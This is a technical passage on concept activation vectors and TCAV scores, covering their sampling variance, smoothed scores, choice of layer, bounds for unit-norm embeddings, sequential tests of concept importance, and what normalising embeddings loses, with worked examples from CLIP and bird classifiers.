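Wenkmann and Garreau tested their result that a CAV's variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew between 10 and 300 random ones, fitted 50 vectors for each number and summed the variances of the vectors' entries. The result held approximately for models of images, tables, text, and images combined with text, whether they used logistic regression, support vector machines or the difference of averages. Ten times as many random examples therefore reduce the typical error to about a third. On tabular data, the difference of averages gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

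Random images are cheap, but more of them cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the concept images. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random draws and find that the covariance of the difference of averages is

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋,

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the embeddings with and without the concept. With 50 striped photographs, the first term stays at Σ₊/50 even if the analyst draws a million random images. Repeated runs against new random images do not reveal this error, because every run uses the same 50 photographs. *FastCAV* recommends at least 60 images per concept, based on how accuracy changed with the size of the sets.

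Splitting the concept examples in half gives an estimate of the noise in a concept vector. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts in language models from stories that express opposite poles, such as warmth and coldness. Some vectors were very similar, such as "warmth vs coldness" and "empathy vs indifference", which had a cosine of 0.94 in Qwen3-8B. To check that these were really different directions, the study computed each vector separately from two halves of the stories, with 500 stories per pole in each half. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the noise estimated from the two halves.

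When examples are few, logistic regression can return a vector that points away from the concept. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) warns of this for 216 examples in 768 dimensions. As a remedy, it reduces the embeddings to 64 dimensions before fitting and reverses the vector if its accuracy on validation examples is below one half.

### Why a stable vector can give an unstable score

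The variance of each input's conceptual sensitivity also falls in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found, however, that the variance of the TCAV score often declines at first and then stops declining. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. Because all inputs share one vector, the signs for borderline inputs can flip together, so testing more zebra photographs does not average out the remaining variance.

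Schnoor and colleagues model this for a single input. Let the estimated sensitivity S follow a normal distribution around the true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples used to fit the vector. The probability that S is positive is

Φ(√N μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If μ/σ is 0.05, this probability is 0.69 for N = 100 and 0.98 for N = 1,600, so more data helps. If μ is zero, it is one half for every N. The sign then has a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

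Kim and colleagues' remedy is to average the score over s runs with different random sets, which divides the variance by s. However, if the number of examples is fixed, each run has fewer of them. If an analyst splits the 1,600 examples into 16 runs of 100, each run has only a 0.69 probability of a positive sign, so the expected score drops from 0.98 to 0.69. Averaging therefore makes the score more stable but moves it towards 0.5, even when the concept has a real effect.

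α-TCAV instead fits one vector to all the examples and replaces the sign with Φ(αS). A very large α reproduces the sign count, while an α near zero gives 0.5 for everything. Schnoor and colleagues derive two values in between.

Setting α† = √N/σ makes the score the probability that μ is positive. If we start with no preference for any value of μ, then after observing S, μ is normally distributed around S with variance σ²/N, so the probability that it is positive is Φ(√N S/σ).

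The other value imitates averaging over s runs. The expected value of Φ(αS) is Φ(αμ/√(1 + α²σ²/N)), and the expected score over s runs is Φ(√(N/s) μ/σ). Setting these equal gives

α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ.

The smooth score's variance is never larger than that of the s runs, because the smooth score equals the average result over all the ways the s runs could have turned out, given their combined vector. This leaves out the randomness that splitting the examples would have added. For a concept with no effect, the smooth score has 2/3 the variance of two runs, and this ratio falls towards 0.64 as the number of runs grows.

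The formulas give these values for one input and s = 5:

| Score | Value when S is two standard errors above zero | Variance when the true sensitivity is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, one vector | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average sign over five runs | 0.84 on average | 0.05 |
| Φ(α*S) | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Φ(α†S) | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Smoothing reduces the instability of a neutral concept, but more data does not eliminate the remaining instability, because none of the variances in the last column depends on N.

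σ differs between inputs in a class, so Schnoor and colleagues estimate the covariance of the vector once and use each input's gradient to compute a standard error for its sensitivity S. They then average Φ(κS/standard error) over the class. Setting κ = 1 gives the probability version, and κ = 1/√(s − 1) simulates s runs. Because S is divided by its standard error, the score measures confidence in the sign of the effect rather than its size, so a tiny sensitivity can score close to 1 if it is estimated precisely enough.

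Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redraws of the examples per setting. The α* version had the lowest variance and closely tracked the average of five runs. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing matters less to someone who only wants a ranking. Smoothing also can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. When they compared the scores with those from a reference vector that gave each bird species equal weight, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly with more examples, because the underlying vector settled on a direction that partly reflected which species had the attribute.

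Given a fixed number of random examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score, whereas Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting a single vector to all of them. Several runs are sensible for the ordinary sign count, but a single vector is better for anyone willing to estimate the covariance. The guarantee of lower variance, however, assumes that the covariance is known exactly and that the vectors are normally distributed.

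### The choice of layer

An analyst has to fit a new concept vector in every layer, because a concept's direction can change between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked difference-of-means vectors through transformers and found that they rotate in the layers where a concept becomes separable. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of such a stretch of layers was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

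At the last hidden layer, every input usually has the same sensitivity, u_k·v, where u_k is the vector of weights for the logit of class k. The TCAV score is then either 0 or 1, and it flips if new random images tilt v slightly past the perpendicular to u_k. Reporting u_k·v and how much it varies between runs is more informative. The official code uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which does vary between inputs because it also includes the weights of the other classes in proportion to their probabilities.

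Aslam and colleagues propose using this one dot product as a cheap substitute for TCAV scores in the preceding layers. This works only if the layers agree. They define the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. They measured it in four networks on five datasets, with 28 concepts and 50 combinations of concept and class. Using the difference of averages, they found that agreement with the last hidden layer was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before it. The exceptions are large, however, as these results for the five preceding layers they tested show, from the latest to the earliest:

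| Network and data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, skin lesions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Inception V3, synthetic shapes | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet photographs | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet121, faces | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

If the last hidden layer gives a score of 0 or 1, a layer with a neutral score of 0.5 has an agreement of 0.5 with it. Agreement near 0.24 is therefore worse than a neutral score would give, since the two layers' scores differ by 0.76 on average and often lead to opposite conclusions. The ImageNet row is for the concept "stripes" in classes such as zebra and tiger, which is the standard use of TCAV.

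The choice of classifier affects agreement too. On ImageNet, a support vector machine raised the agreement in ResNet50's second column from 0.66 to 0.93. Aslam and colleagues recommend it for that dataset and suggest that the difference of averages may give a worse vector on complex data. On most of the other datasets, the difference of averages gave higher agreement. Its scores also varied less between runs in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset.

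Low variation between runs doesn't show that a score is right. In DenseNet121, the scores for faces had an average standard deviation of 0.003, yet the agreement between the last hidden layer and the layer just before it was 0.20. Repeating the test with new random images would have reproduced both results, even though they contradict each other. To learn about an earlier layer, an analyst should therefore compute the score at that layer, and anyone who reports a TCAV score should name the layer.

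## What unit-norm embeddings guarantee about a concept score

A raw concept score v·z depends on how closely the embedding z points in the direction of the concept vector v and on the length of z. Dividing every embedding by its length leaves only its direction and puts all scores in the same fixed range. Researchers can then calculate in advance the most a score can change when the input, the concept vector or the sample changes.

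### The bound

If v and z both have length one, then

‖v − z‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖z‖² − 2 v·z = 2 − 2 v·z.

A squared length cannot be negative, so v·z is at most 1. In the same way, ‖v + z‖² = 2 + 2 v·z, so v·z is at least −1. The score is 1 only if z equals v, and −1 only if z points in exactly the opposite direction. In between, it is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of any length, the result becomes the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

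|v·z| ≤ ‖v‖ ‖z‖.

If only v has length one, the limit is the length of z, which differs from input to input. An embedding of length 50 with a cosine of 0.2 to v scores 10, while one of length 5 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 4.5. The first ranks higher, although it points 78 degrees away from v and the second only 26 degrees away. Normalising changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.9 and reverses the order. (It also discards whatever the length of 50 could have revealed about the input.)

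The first equation also shows that ranking unit-norm embeddings by concept score is the same as ranking them by how close they are to v. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45 from v, and a score of 0.2 to a distance of 1.26.

Unit norm also limits how high an embedding z can score on several concepts at once. If the concept vectors are perpendicular, the squared scores add up to at most the squared length of z, which is 1. An embedding that scores 0.9 for stripes can therefore score at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 for any concept whose vector is perpendicular to the stripes vector.

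### Similar inputs and inaccurate vectors

For a unit concept vector v, the scores of two embeddings z and z′ differ by v·(z − z′), whose absolute value is at most ‖z − z′‖ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This bound holds even if the embeddings are not normalised, but when they have unit norm, their cosine determines the distance. For example, if painting stripes on an image produces an embedding whose cosine with the original is 0.98, the distance is √(2 − 1.96) = 0.2, so the score for stripes, or for any other concept, changes by at most 0.2. Similar scores do not imply similar embeddings, because two very different images can have the same score for stripes.

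Normalisation also limits the effect of an error in the concept vector. If the fitted vector v′ is at an angle a to the intended vector v, the distance between them is 2 sin(a/2), so the score of a unit-norm embedding shifts by at most that amount. For 10 degrees the limit is 0.17. Without normalisation, the same error could shift the score of an embedding of length 50 by 8.7.

The limit is large for some of the angles in the previous section:

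| Source of the disagreement between two vectors | Angle | Largest possible shift in score |
|---|---|---|
| A small error, for comparison | 10° | 0.17 |
| *FastCAV*'s difference of averages against a support vector machine | 26–36° | 0.45–0.62 |
| The concept's own direction against the best separator, in the lighting example | 45° | 0.77 |
| Support vector machines fitted against different random images | 63–77° | 1.05–1.25 |

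An error in the direction of v changes scores near zero the most. In the worst case, an error of 10 degrees changes a score from 0.087 to −0.087. The same error lowers the score of an embedding that points exactly along v only from 1 to 0.985. A small error in v therefore has little effect on a high score, but it can reverse a decision based on whether the score is positive.

The scores of most embeddings shift by much less than the limit. If z points in a random direction in d dimensions, the typical shift is 2 sin(a/2)/√d, or about 0.008 for a = 10 degrees and d = 512. The typical score of such an embedding is only about 1/√512 = 0.044, so the shift is about a sixth of the score. In high-dimensional layers, scores can occupy a small part of the range from −1 to 1, so a shift that looks negligible against the whole range may be significant relative to the scores.

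More examples reduce only the sampling error. A CAV's variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve a typical error if it is small. For example, reducing the error from 10 degrees to 5 lowers the limit on the concept score's shift from 0.17 to 0.09.

### Averages over many inputs

Analysts often average concept scores, for example to compare zebras with horses. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far an average is likely to be from its true mean when every value lies in a known interval. For n independent values in an interval of width c, the probability that the average misses the true mean by t or more is at most

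2 exp(−2nt²/c²).

Scores of unit-norm embeddings lie in an interval of width 2, which gives 2 exp(−nt²/2). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = √(2 ln 40 / n),

or 0.19 for 200 inputs. If 200 zebra photographs have an average score of 0.35, the mean for all zebra photographs from the same source lies between 0.16 and 0.54 with 95% confidence. For raw embeddings of length up to 50, the margin of error would be 9.6 instead of 0.19. With no limit on length, the inequality gives no answer at all.

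The guarantee is very conservative because it covers every distribution of scores, including the worst case, in which half the inputs score −1 and half score 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of error of 0.014 for the same 200 photographs, whereas reducing Hoeffding's margin to even 0.05 would take 2,952 photographs. The normal approximation is usually more useful, although it is not exact for a finite sample.

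Both calculations require independent inputs, so 200 frames from one video do not count as 200 photographs. The analyst must also choose v without using the photographs being averaged. Testing several concepts on the same photographs requires a wider margin. With 20 concepts, the margin must rise from 0.19 to 0.26 for all 20 averages to be within it at once with 95% confidence.

### Margins and the perceptron

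Unit norm also limits how long it takes to find a separating hyperplane, if a good one exists. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with the weights w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time. The label y is +1 for an example with the concept and −1 for one without it. If y(w·z) is not positive, the algorithm has made a mistake and adds yz to w. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged.

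Suppose a hyperplane through the origin separates the examples with margin m, meaning that some unit vector v gives y(v·z) ≥ m for every example. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof of Novikoff's 1962 theorem, which limits the number of mistakes M that the perceptron makes in this case. For unit-norm embeddings, the proof is as follows.

1. Each mistake raises v·w by y(v·z), which is at least m. After M mistakes, v·w is at least Mm.
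2. Each mistake changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w·z) + ‖z‖². The first term is zero or negative, because the example was a mistake, and the second is 1. After M mistakes, ‖w‖² is therefore at most M.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, v·w is at most ‖w‖. So Mm ≤ √M, which means that M ≤ 1/m².

For unit-norm embeddings, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 100 mistakes, and a margin of 0.02 allows at most 2,500. This limit does not depend on the number of examples or dimensions. For embeddings of length up to r and a margin of m, the limit is r²/m², so one very long embedding raises the limit for the whole set.

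The analyst seldom knows the margin m, but can use the theorem to put an upper bound on it from the number of mistakes the perceptron makes. If the perceptron has made 101 mistakes while cycling through a set of unit-norm embeddings, no hyperplane through the origin separates them with a margin of 0.1 or more, though one may separate them with a narrower margin.

Most CAV classifiers also fit a threshold b. Adding an extra entry of 1 to every embedding turns the threshold into one more weight, so the same proof applies. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) gives the limit as (r² + 1)/γ², where γ is the margin. For unit-norm embeddings this is 2/γ², if γ is the margin after adding the extra entry. In terms of the original margin m, the limit is 2(1 + b²)/m². This is less than 4/m² because a hyperplane that separates points on the unit sphere has |b| below 1.

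Real concept examples are often not quite separable. Mohri and Rostamizadeh extend the limit to this case by adding up how far the misjudged examples fall short of the margin, each as a multiple of m. An example exactly on the boundary has a shortfall of 1. If the shortfalls in one pass add up to L, the number of mistakes in that pass is at most

(1/m + √L)².

With m = 0.1 and L = 9, this gives 169 instead of 100. Unit norm again limits the effect of any single example, because y(v·z) cannot be below −1, so the shortfall cannot exceed 1 + 1/m, which is 11 here.

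None of this guarantees a good concept vector. The perceptron stops at the first separator it finds, and its direction depends on the order of the examples. The guarantee for new inputs is also weak at the sample sizes common in TCAV. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of a perceptron that separates n examples is at most

(4/n)(6(r² + 1)/γ² + ln(e/δ)).

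For unit-norm embeddings, δ = 0.05 and a generous margin of 0.5, the bound on the error rate is 208/n, where n is the number of examples. With 100 examples, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. About 4,160 examples are needed to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. Measuring held-out accuracy is far more informative than calculating this bound.

### Models that normalise by design

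With an ordinary image classifier, the analyst adds the normalising step, but some models already include it. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has one encoder for images and another for text. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Closeness here means the cosine between the two normalised embeddings (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

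An analyst can get a concept vector v without any example images by encoding a phrase such as "a striped object" with the text encoder and normalising the result. The concept score v·z is then the same kind of cosine that training adjusted.

*Text2Concept* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues) extends this to image models trained without text. The method fits a linear layer that maps such a model's embeddings to CLIP's embeddings of the same images, then takes cosines with text vectors. Scores for "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, than on ImageNet. Because the scores are cosines, a difference in embedding length between the two collections cannot explain the higher scores.

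### Sequential tests of concept importance

In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) use concept scores to test whether a model's prediction depends on a concept, while controlling the false positive rate. The concept vector can be a CAV or a CLIP text embedding. They call the embedding's projection onto this vector the "amount" of the concept, and note that it lies in [−1, 1] "with appropriate normalization".

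The simplest null hypothesis is that the model's output for a class is statistically independent of the concept score over a population of inputs. A stricter test checks whether the two are independent given the scores for other concepts. For example, the score for "stick" may help predict the output for "dog" by itself but add nothing once the scores for "tail" and "paws" are known. A local test checks whether fixing a concept at its observed score for a single image changes the distribution of the output.

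All of these tests work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor's wealth K starts at 1 and changes in each round according to

K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + f_t κ_t),

where f_t is the fraction of the wealth at stake, which the bettor chooses before seeing the data for the round, and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is zero, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a false positive rate of 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

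Suppose the bettor stakes half the wealth each round. With a steady payoff of 0.4, the wealth grows by 20% per round and passes 20 in round 17. With a payoff of 0.1, passing 20 takes 62 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam use this difference to rank concepts, treating those that lead to an earlier rejection as more important.

Each round of the simplest test uses two inputs, each with an output and a concept score. The test swaps the two scores to create two artificial pairs. If output and score are independent, the artificial pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. A function ρ_t, which the test estimates from earlier rounds, gives higher values to combinations that are more common among real pairs than independence would predict. The payoff is

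κ_t = tanh(sum of ρ_t for the real pairs − sum of ρ_t for the artificial pairs).

The payoffs lie between −1 and 1 whatever the concept scores are, because tanh maps every real number into that range. Under the null hypothesis, a positive difference is as likely as a negative one of the same size, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so the average payoff is zero. Neither result requires normalised embeddings.

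In one experiment, Teneggi and Sulam drew concept values from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so half of the values were below −1. When the output did not depend on the concept, the test still rejected the null hypothesis less than 5% of the time.

For real images, the tests compare scores with a kernel, a similarity measure whose scale they set from the distances between observed scores. Multiplying every score by 50 would therefore not affect the result, but dividing each embedding by its own length does, because it changes the scores by different factors. With normalised embeddings, the analyst tests whether the output depends on the cosine rather than on the raw projection. Normalising doesn't affect whether the test is valid.

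#### Perpendicular but not independent

Unit norm has a more surprising role in one of Teneggi and Sulam's proofs. Suppose the logit is u_k·z and the class's weight vector u_k is perpendicular to the concept vector v. By Aslam and colleagues' theorem for affine maps, every input then has a sensitivity of u_k·v = 0 and the TCAV score is 0, so it seems that the concept cannot matter.

Teneggi and Sulam show that the logit and the concept score can be dependent even when moving z along v does not change the logit. They assume that u_k, v and z all have length one and that the embeddings are spread evenly over the unit sphere. A concept score of 0.9 then limits the logit to between −0.44 and 0.44, while a score of 0 allows any logit from −1 to 1.

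The dependence in this example comes entirely from the unit norm. If the entries of z were independent standard normal variables before normalising, the two raw projections would be independent. The dependence weakens quickly as the dimension d grows, because the correlation between the squared score and the squared logit is −1/(d − 1), which is −0.5 in three dimensions and −0.002 in 512. In practice, the two methods are much more likely to disagree because concepts are correlated. A test of independence can detect a concept that merely accompanies what the classifier uses, while sensitivity measures the effect of a step along v.

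#### Results on real images

Teneggi and Sulam applied their tests to eight vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP. For each of ten animal classes, they tested 20 attributes, ten that the animal has and ten that it lacks, and counted the ten highest-ranked as important. They compared these ten with the annotations using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected attributes that are correct with the share of correct attributes that are selected. The simplest test scored 0.65 and the stricter one 0.57. Ranking attributes by their weights in a linear classifier trained on concept scores gave 0.53.

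Choosing ten attributes at random would give 0.5 on average, so the tests recovered the annotations only moderately well. The absence of an attribute may also be useful to a model, since a lack of stripes helps rule out a zebra.

The local test achieved 0.93 on photographs of birds, but Teneggi and Sulam used human annotations instead of concept scores in that experiment. The result therefore supports the testing procedure but is not evidence about projections.

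### What unit norm does not secure

A concept may not be linearly separable even when every embedding has unit norm. Suppose two striped images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and two plain ones have (0, 1) and (0, −1). All four have length one, and every concept score lies between −1 and 1. But no line separates the striped images from the plain ones, because a separating line would put the averages of the two pairs on opposite sides, and both averages are the origin. Normalising can even destroy separability, because embeddings that differ only in length become identical.

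Moayeri and colleagues scored images for 28 attributes by the cosine between CLIP text vectors and mapped ResNet-50 embeddings. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image with an attribute scores higher than a random image without it, was 0.8. Perfect separation along these vectors would give 1. Another vector might separate some of the attributes better, but the fixed range of the cosine does not guarantee that such a vector exists.

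The length of the gradient, not the length of z, limits conceptual sensitivity. For example, Zebra C in the first section had a unit-norm embedding, (0, −1), and a concept score of −0.6, but its sensitivity was 5.4.

CLIP's gradient is long by design. To classify an image, CLIP can encode a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra" for each class and use the normalised text embedding as the class's weight vector u_k. If the logits were plain cosines, a classifier with 1,000 classes could give no class a probability above about 0.7%, even if that class had a cosine of 1 and all the others had −1. CLIP therefore multiplies the cosine, and therefore the gradient, by a learned scale s, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* caps at 100. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the scales of 48 CLIP models ranged from 57 to 92 at the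 end of training.

The logit is then h_k(z) = s(u_k·z), where z is the normalised embedding. Its gradient with respect to z is s u_k, which has length s. If the scale s is 90 and u_k has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept vector, the sensitivity is 27 for every image.

**The range of the TCAV score.** Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score as a fraction of inputs, so it lies between 0 and 1 for embeddings and gradients of any length. Schnoor and colleagues write the score as an average of zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. For a fixed concept vector v and 200 independent inputs, the score is within 0.10 of its true value with 95% confidence, whether or not the analyst normalises the embeddings. This margin covers only the error from sampling inputs, not the error in v.

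## What normalising embeddings loses or distorts

Suppose two plain images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 0), and two striped images have (3, 0) and (4, 0). A threshold of 2.5 on the first entry separates the plain images from the striped ones. Dividing each embedding by its length turns all four into (1, 0), so no classifier, linear or not, can then tell the two groups apart.

Normalising embeddings can destroy linear separability only if the separating hyperplane does not pass through the origin. Dividing an embedding z by its positive length ‖z‖ does not change the sign of v·z, so a hyperplane through the origin that separates the raw embeddings also separates the normalised embeddings ẑ = z/‖z‖. For any other hyperplane, the condition v·z > b becomes v·ẑ > b/‖z‖, so the threshold depends on the embedding's original length.

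Normalising can also make an inseparable concept linearly separable. Suppose two striped images have embeddings (1, 0) and (9, 0), and two plain ones have embeddings (4, 1) and (4, −1). No line separates the striped images from the plain ones, because the point (4, 0) lies between the two striped embeddings and also between the two plain ones. After normalising, both striped images are at (1, 0) and the plain ones are at about (0.97, ±0.24), so a threshold of 0.98 on the first entry separates them.

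### When length carries information

In an ordinary image classifier, the later layers receive the unnormalised embedding z, so its length can affect the prediction. In models such as CLIP, the training loss depends only on the directions of the embeddings, so one might expect their lengths to be meaningless.

Normalising an embedding discards its length, which can carry information about the image. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, which studies networks that learn from unlabelled images by raising the cosine between the embeddings of two altered copies of the same picture. Networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs gave shorter embeddings to pictures from CIFAR-100, which has other classes, and vice versa. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on images with longer embeddings,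 and people agreed more often about what those images showed.

In a model trained on cosine similarity, an embedding's length roughly measures how familiar the input is, rather than how strongly it shows a concept such as stripes. Draganov and colleagues trace this to training. Each training step moves an embedding at right angles to itself, which can only lengthen it, so images that resemble many others tend to end up with the longest embeddings. A raw concept score would therefore favour typical photographs over unusual ones. Normalising removes this bias, but the analyst may want to keep the lengths in a separate column to flag unfamiliar inputs.

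Normalising embeddings can remove length information that is useful in text search. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, trained search models with scores that normalise the query, the document, both or neither. For a fixed query, the query's length multiplies every score by the same number, so only the documents' lengths can change the ranking. A concept score has the same structure, with v as the query and z as the document. On BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, the model Contriever scored 12.7 out of 100 when it kept the document's length and 7.4 when it used the cosine. This advantage depends on training. A model built on Qwen3 did not learn useful document lengths, and using them made its results worse. For CLIP, whose training treats images and texts symmetrically, the cosine worked better.

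*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defends the cosine for models trained on normalised embeddings, but describes normalising any other model's embeddings afterwards as a real problem, because this cannot undo distortions that training introduced in the angles. Most networks to which people apply TCAV were not trained on normalised embeddings. For these, an analyst can fit the concept classifier with and without normalising and compare the held-out accuracies. If normalising clearly lowers the accuracy, the length of the embeddings helped to identify the concept.

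### An audit of bird classifiers

A concept bottleneck model predicts a label from a list of named concept scores, such as "has red wing". The standard test for these models is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, usually with 112 concepts. A concept's score is normally the dot product of a weight vector with the embedding, so it depends on the lengths of both vectors and the cosine between them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* measured how much each factor contributes by training four versions of one model. In these results, a concept counts as saturated when its score reaches the extreme of its range.

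| | Standard | Embeddings normalised | Weights normalised | Both normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance due to the two lengths | 99.7% | 65.1% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Score variance due to the cosine | 0.3% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Correlation of embedding length with saturation | 0.575 | −0.017 | 0.520 | below 0.001 |
| Correlation of weight length with saturation | 0.197 | 0.382 | −0.039 | below 0.001 |
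| Concept accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| Species accuracy | 39.8% | 18.3% | 40.4% | 3.4% |

In the standard model, a long embedding saturates many concepts at once, so a high score for "red wing" may reflect the embedding's length more than its direction. Normalising only the embeddings does not solve this, because training compensates with longer weights, whose average length rose from 0.978 to 4.299. Normalising only the weights changes almost nothing. Normalising both removes the saturation, but the model then identifies only 3.4% of the birds, compared with 0.5% by guessing.

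Normalising embeddings hardly changes concept accuracy, probably because a score's sign depends only on the cosine. The cosine therefore matters more for deciding whether a concept is present than its 0.3% share of the variance suggests.

The audit concludes from the fall in species accuracy that length carries information about the species. That is probably part of the explanation, but the narrow range of the scores may also contribute. The sigmoid function maps a score of −1 to a probability of 0.27 and a score of 1 to 0.73, so without a learned scale like CLIP's, the species classifier would receive inputs that barely differ. Other models in the audit also used cosines and did much better. A linear classifier fitted afterwards to the cosine scores of a ResNet50 identified 65% of the birds. The network and training differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but cosine scores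 can evidently contain a lot of information about species.

Normalising embeddings to unit length also limits how high one embedding can score on several concepts at once. With 25 equally present concepts whose vectors are perpendicular, no score can exceed 0.2. The audit avoided this limit by giving each concept its own embedding, which raised the ResNet50's concept accuracy from 82.5% to 95.8% and the share of birds identified from 65% to 72%. TCAV uses the same embedding for every concept at a given layer, so the limit applies to its normalised concept scores.

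### Scores that crowd together

Normalised scores depend on angles measured from the origin, which may be a poor reference point. Suppose striped images cluster at (10, 1) and plain ones at (10, −1). The cosine between the clusters is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason why unit vectors may fail to represent concepts.

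The effect on the concept score depends on v. If v points from the origin to the striped cluster, the striped images score 1 and the plain ones 0.98. If v is the normal of the boundary between the clusters, (0, 1), the scores are about 0.1 and −0.1. Both vectors rank the images correctly, but the scores cover only a small part of the range from −1 to 1. A reader who takes 0.98 to mean "almost certainly striped" will misclassify every plain image.

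The length R of the average normalised embedding measures this crowding. R² equals the average cosine over all pairs of embeddings, including each embedding paired with itself. R also limits how much concept scores can vary. Along any full set of perpendicular directions, the squared scores of a unit-norm embedding add up to 1, and the squares of the average scores add up to R². The variances therefore add up to 1 − R², so no concept score can have a standard deviation above √(1 − R²).

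Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) measured R in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*. Their values for CLIP's image embeddings give the other two columns here:

| Images | R | Average cosine | Largest possible standard deviation of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas (BRSET) | 0.986 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.970 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Food (Recipes5k) | 0.810 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
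| Everyday scenes (COCO-QA) | 0.691 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The standard deviation of a score reaches the value in the last column only if all the variation lies along v. If the variation in the X-ray embeddings were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.011. Embeddings of medical images cluster more tightly because the images resemble one another more, but the clustering also depends on the model. For MedSigLIP, which was trained on medical data, R was only 0.735 on the same X-rays.

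Crowding also occurs outside CLIP, in UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. In its middle layers, random pairs of text activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.75, and random pairs of image activations average 0.74, according to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026).

CLIP's text and image embeddings form separate clusters, which also complicates the use of concept vectors from its text encoder. *Modest-Align* (2025) measured image-text similarity in four datasets and found values concentrated around 0.30, with the highest average, 0.3048, on COCO. A score of 0.3 for "a striped object" can therefore be a strong result, even though the maximum is 1.

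The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared six text encoders on the same pairs of sentences, and their cosines differed by 0.181 on average. Fitting an increasing curve from each encoder's cosines to human similarity ratings reduced the average difference to between 0.073 and 0.078. The rest remained because the encoders sometimes rank pairs differently, and an increasing curve preserves each encoder's ranking.

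A simpler remedy is to rescale each concept's scores so that the lowest in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, as *CHOQOLATE* (2026) does for a bottleneck model built on CLIP. This makes the differences visible, but a score of 0 for stripes then means "the least striped training image" rather than "no stripes". A single outlier can also compress all the other scores.

### Concept whitening

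Subtracting the average is not always enough. For example, four clusters of images at (6, 4), (4, 6), (−6, −4) and (−4, −6) already average to the origin, so subtracting the average changes nothing. Batch normalisation also rescales each entry separately, but both entries vary equally here, so the angles would stay the same. The first two clusters still have a cosine of 0.92 because the four clusters are spread mostly along the diagonal. If those two clusters represent unrelated concepts, their vectors will look like near-duplicates.

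Chen and colleagues' solution is a layer that reshapes the space while the network trains. It applies three operations to each embedding:

1. It subtracts the average embedding m.
2. It multiplies the result by a whitening matrix W, chosen so that the new entries are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. This requires WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the embeddings.
3. It rotates the space so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis.

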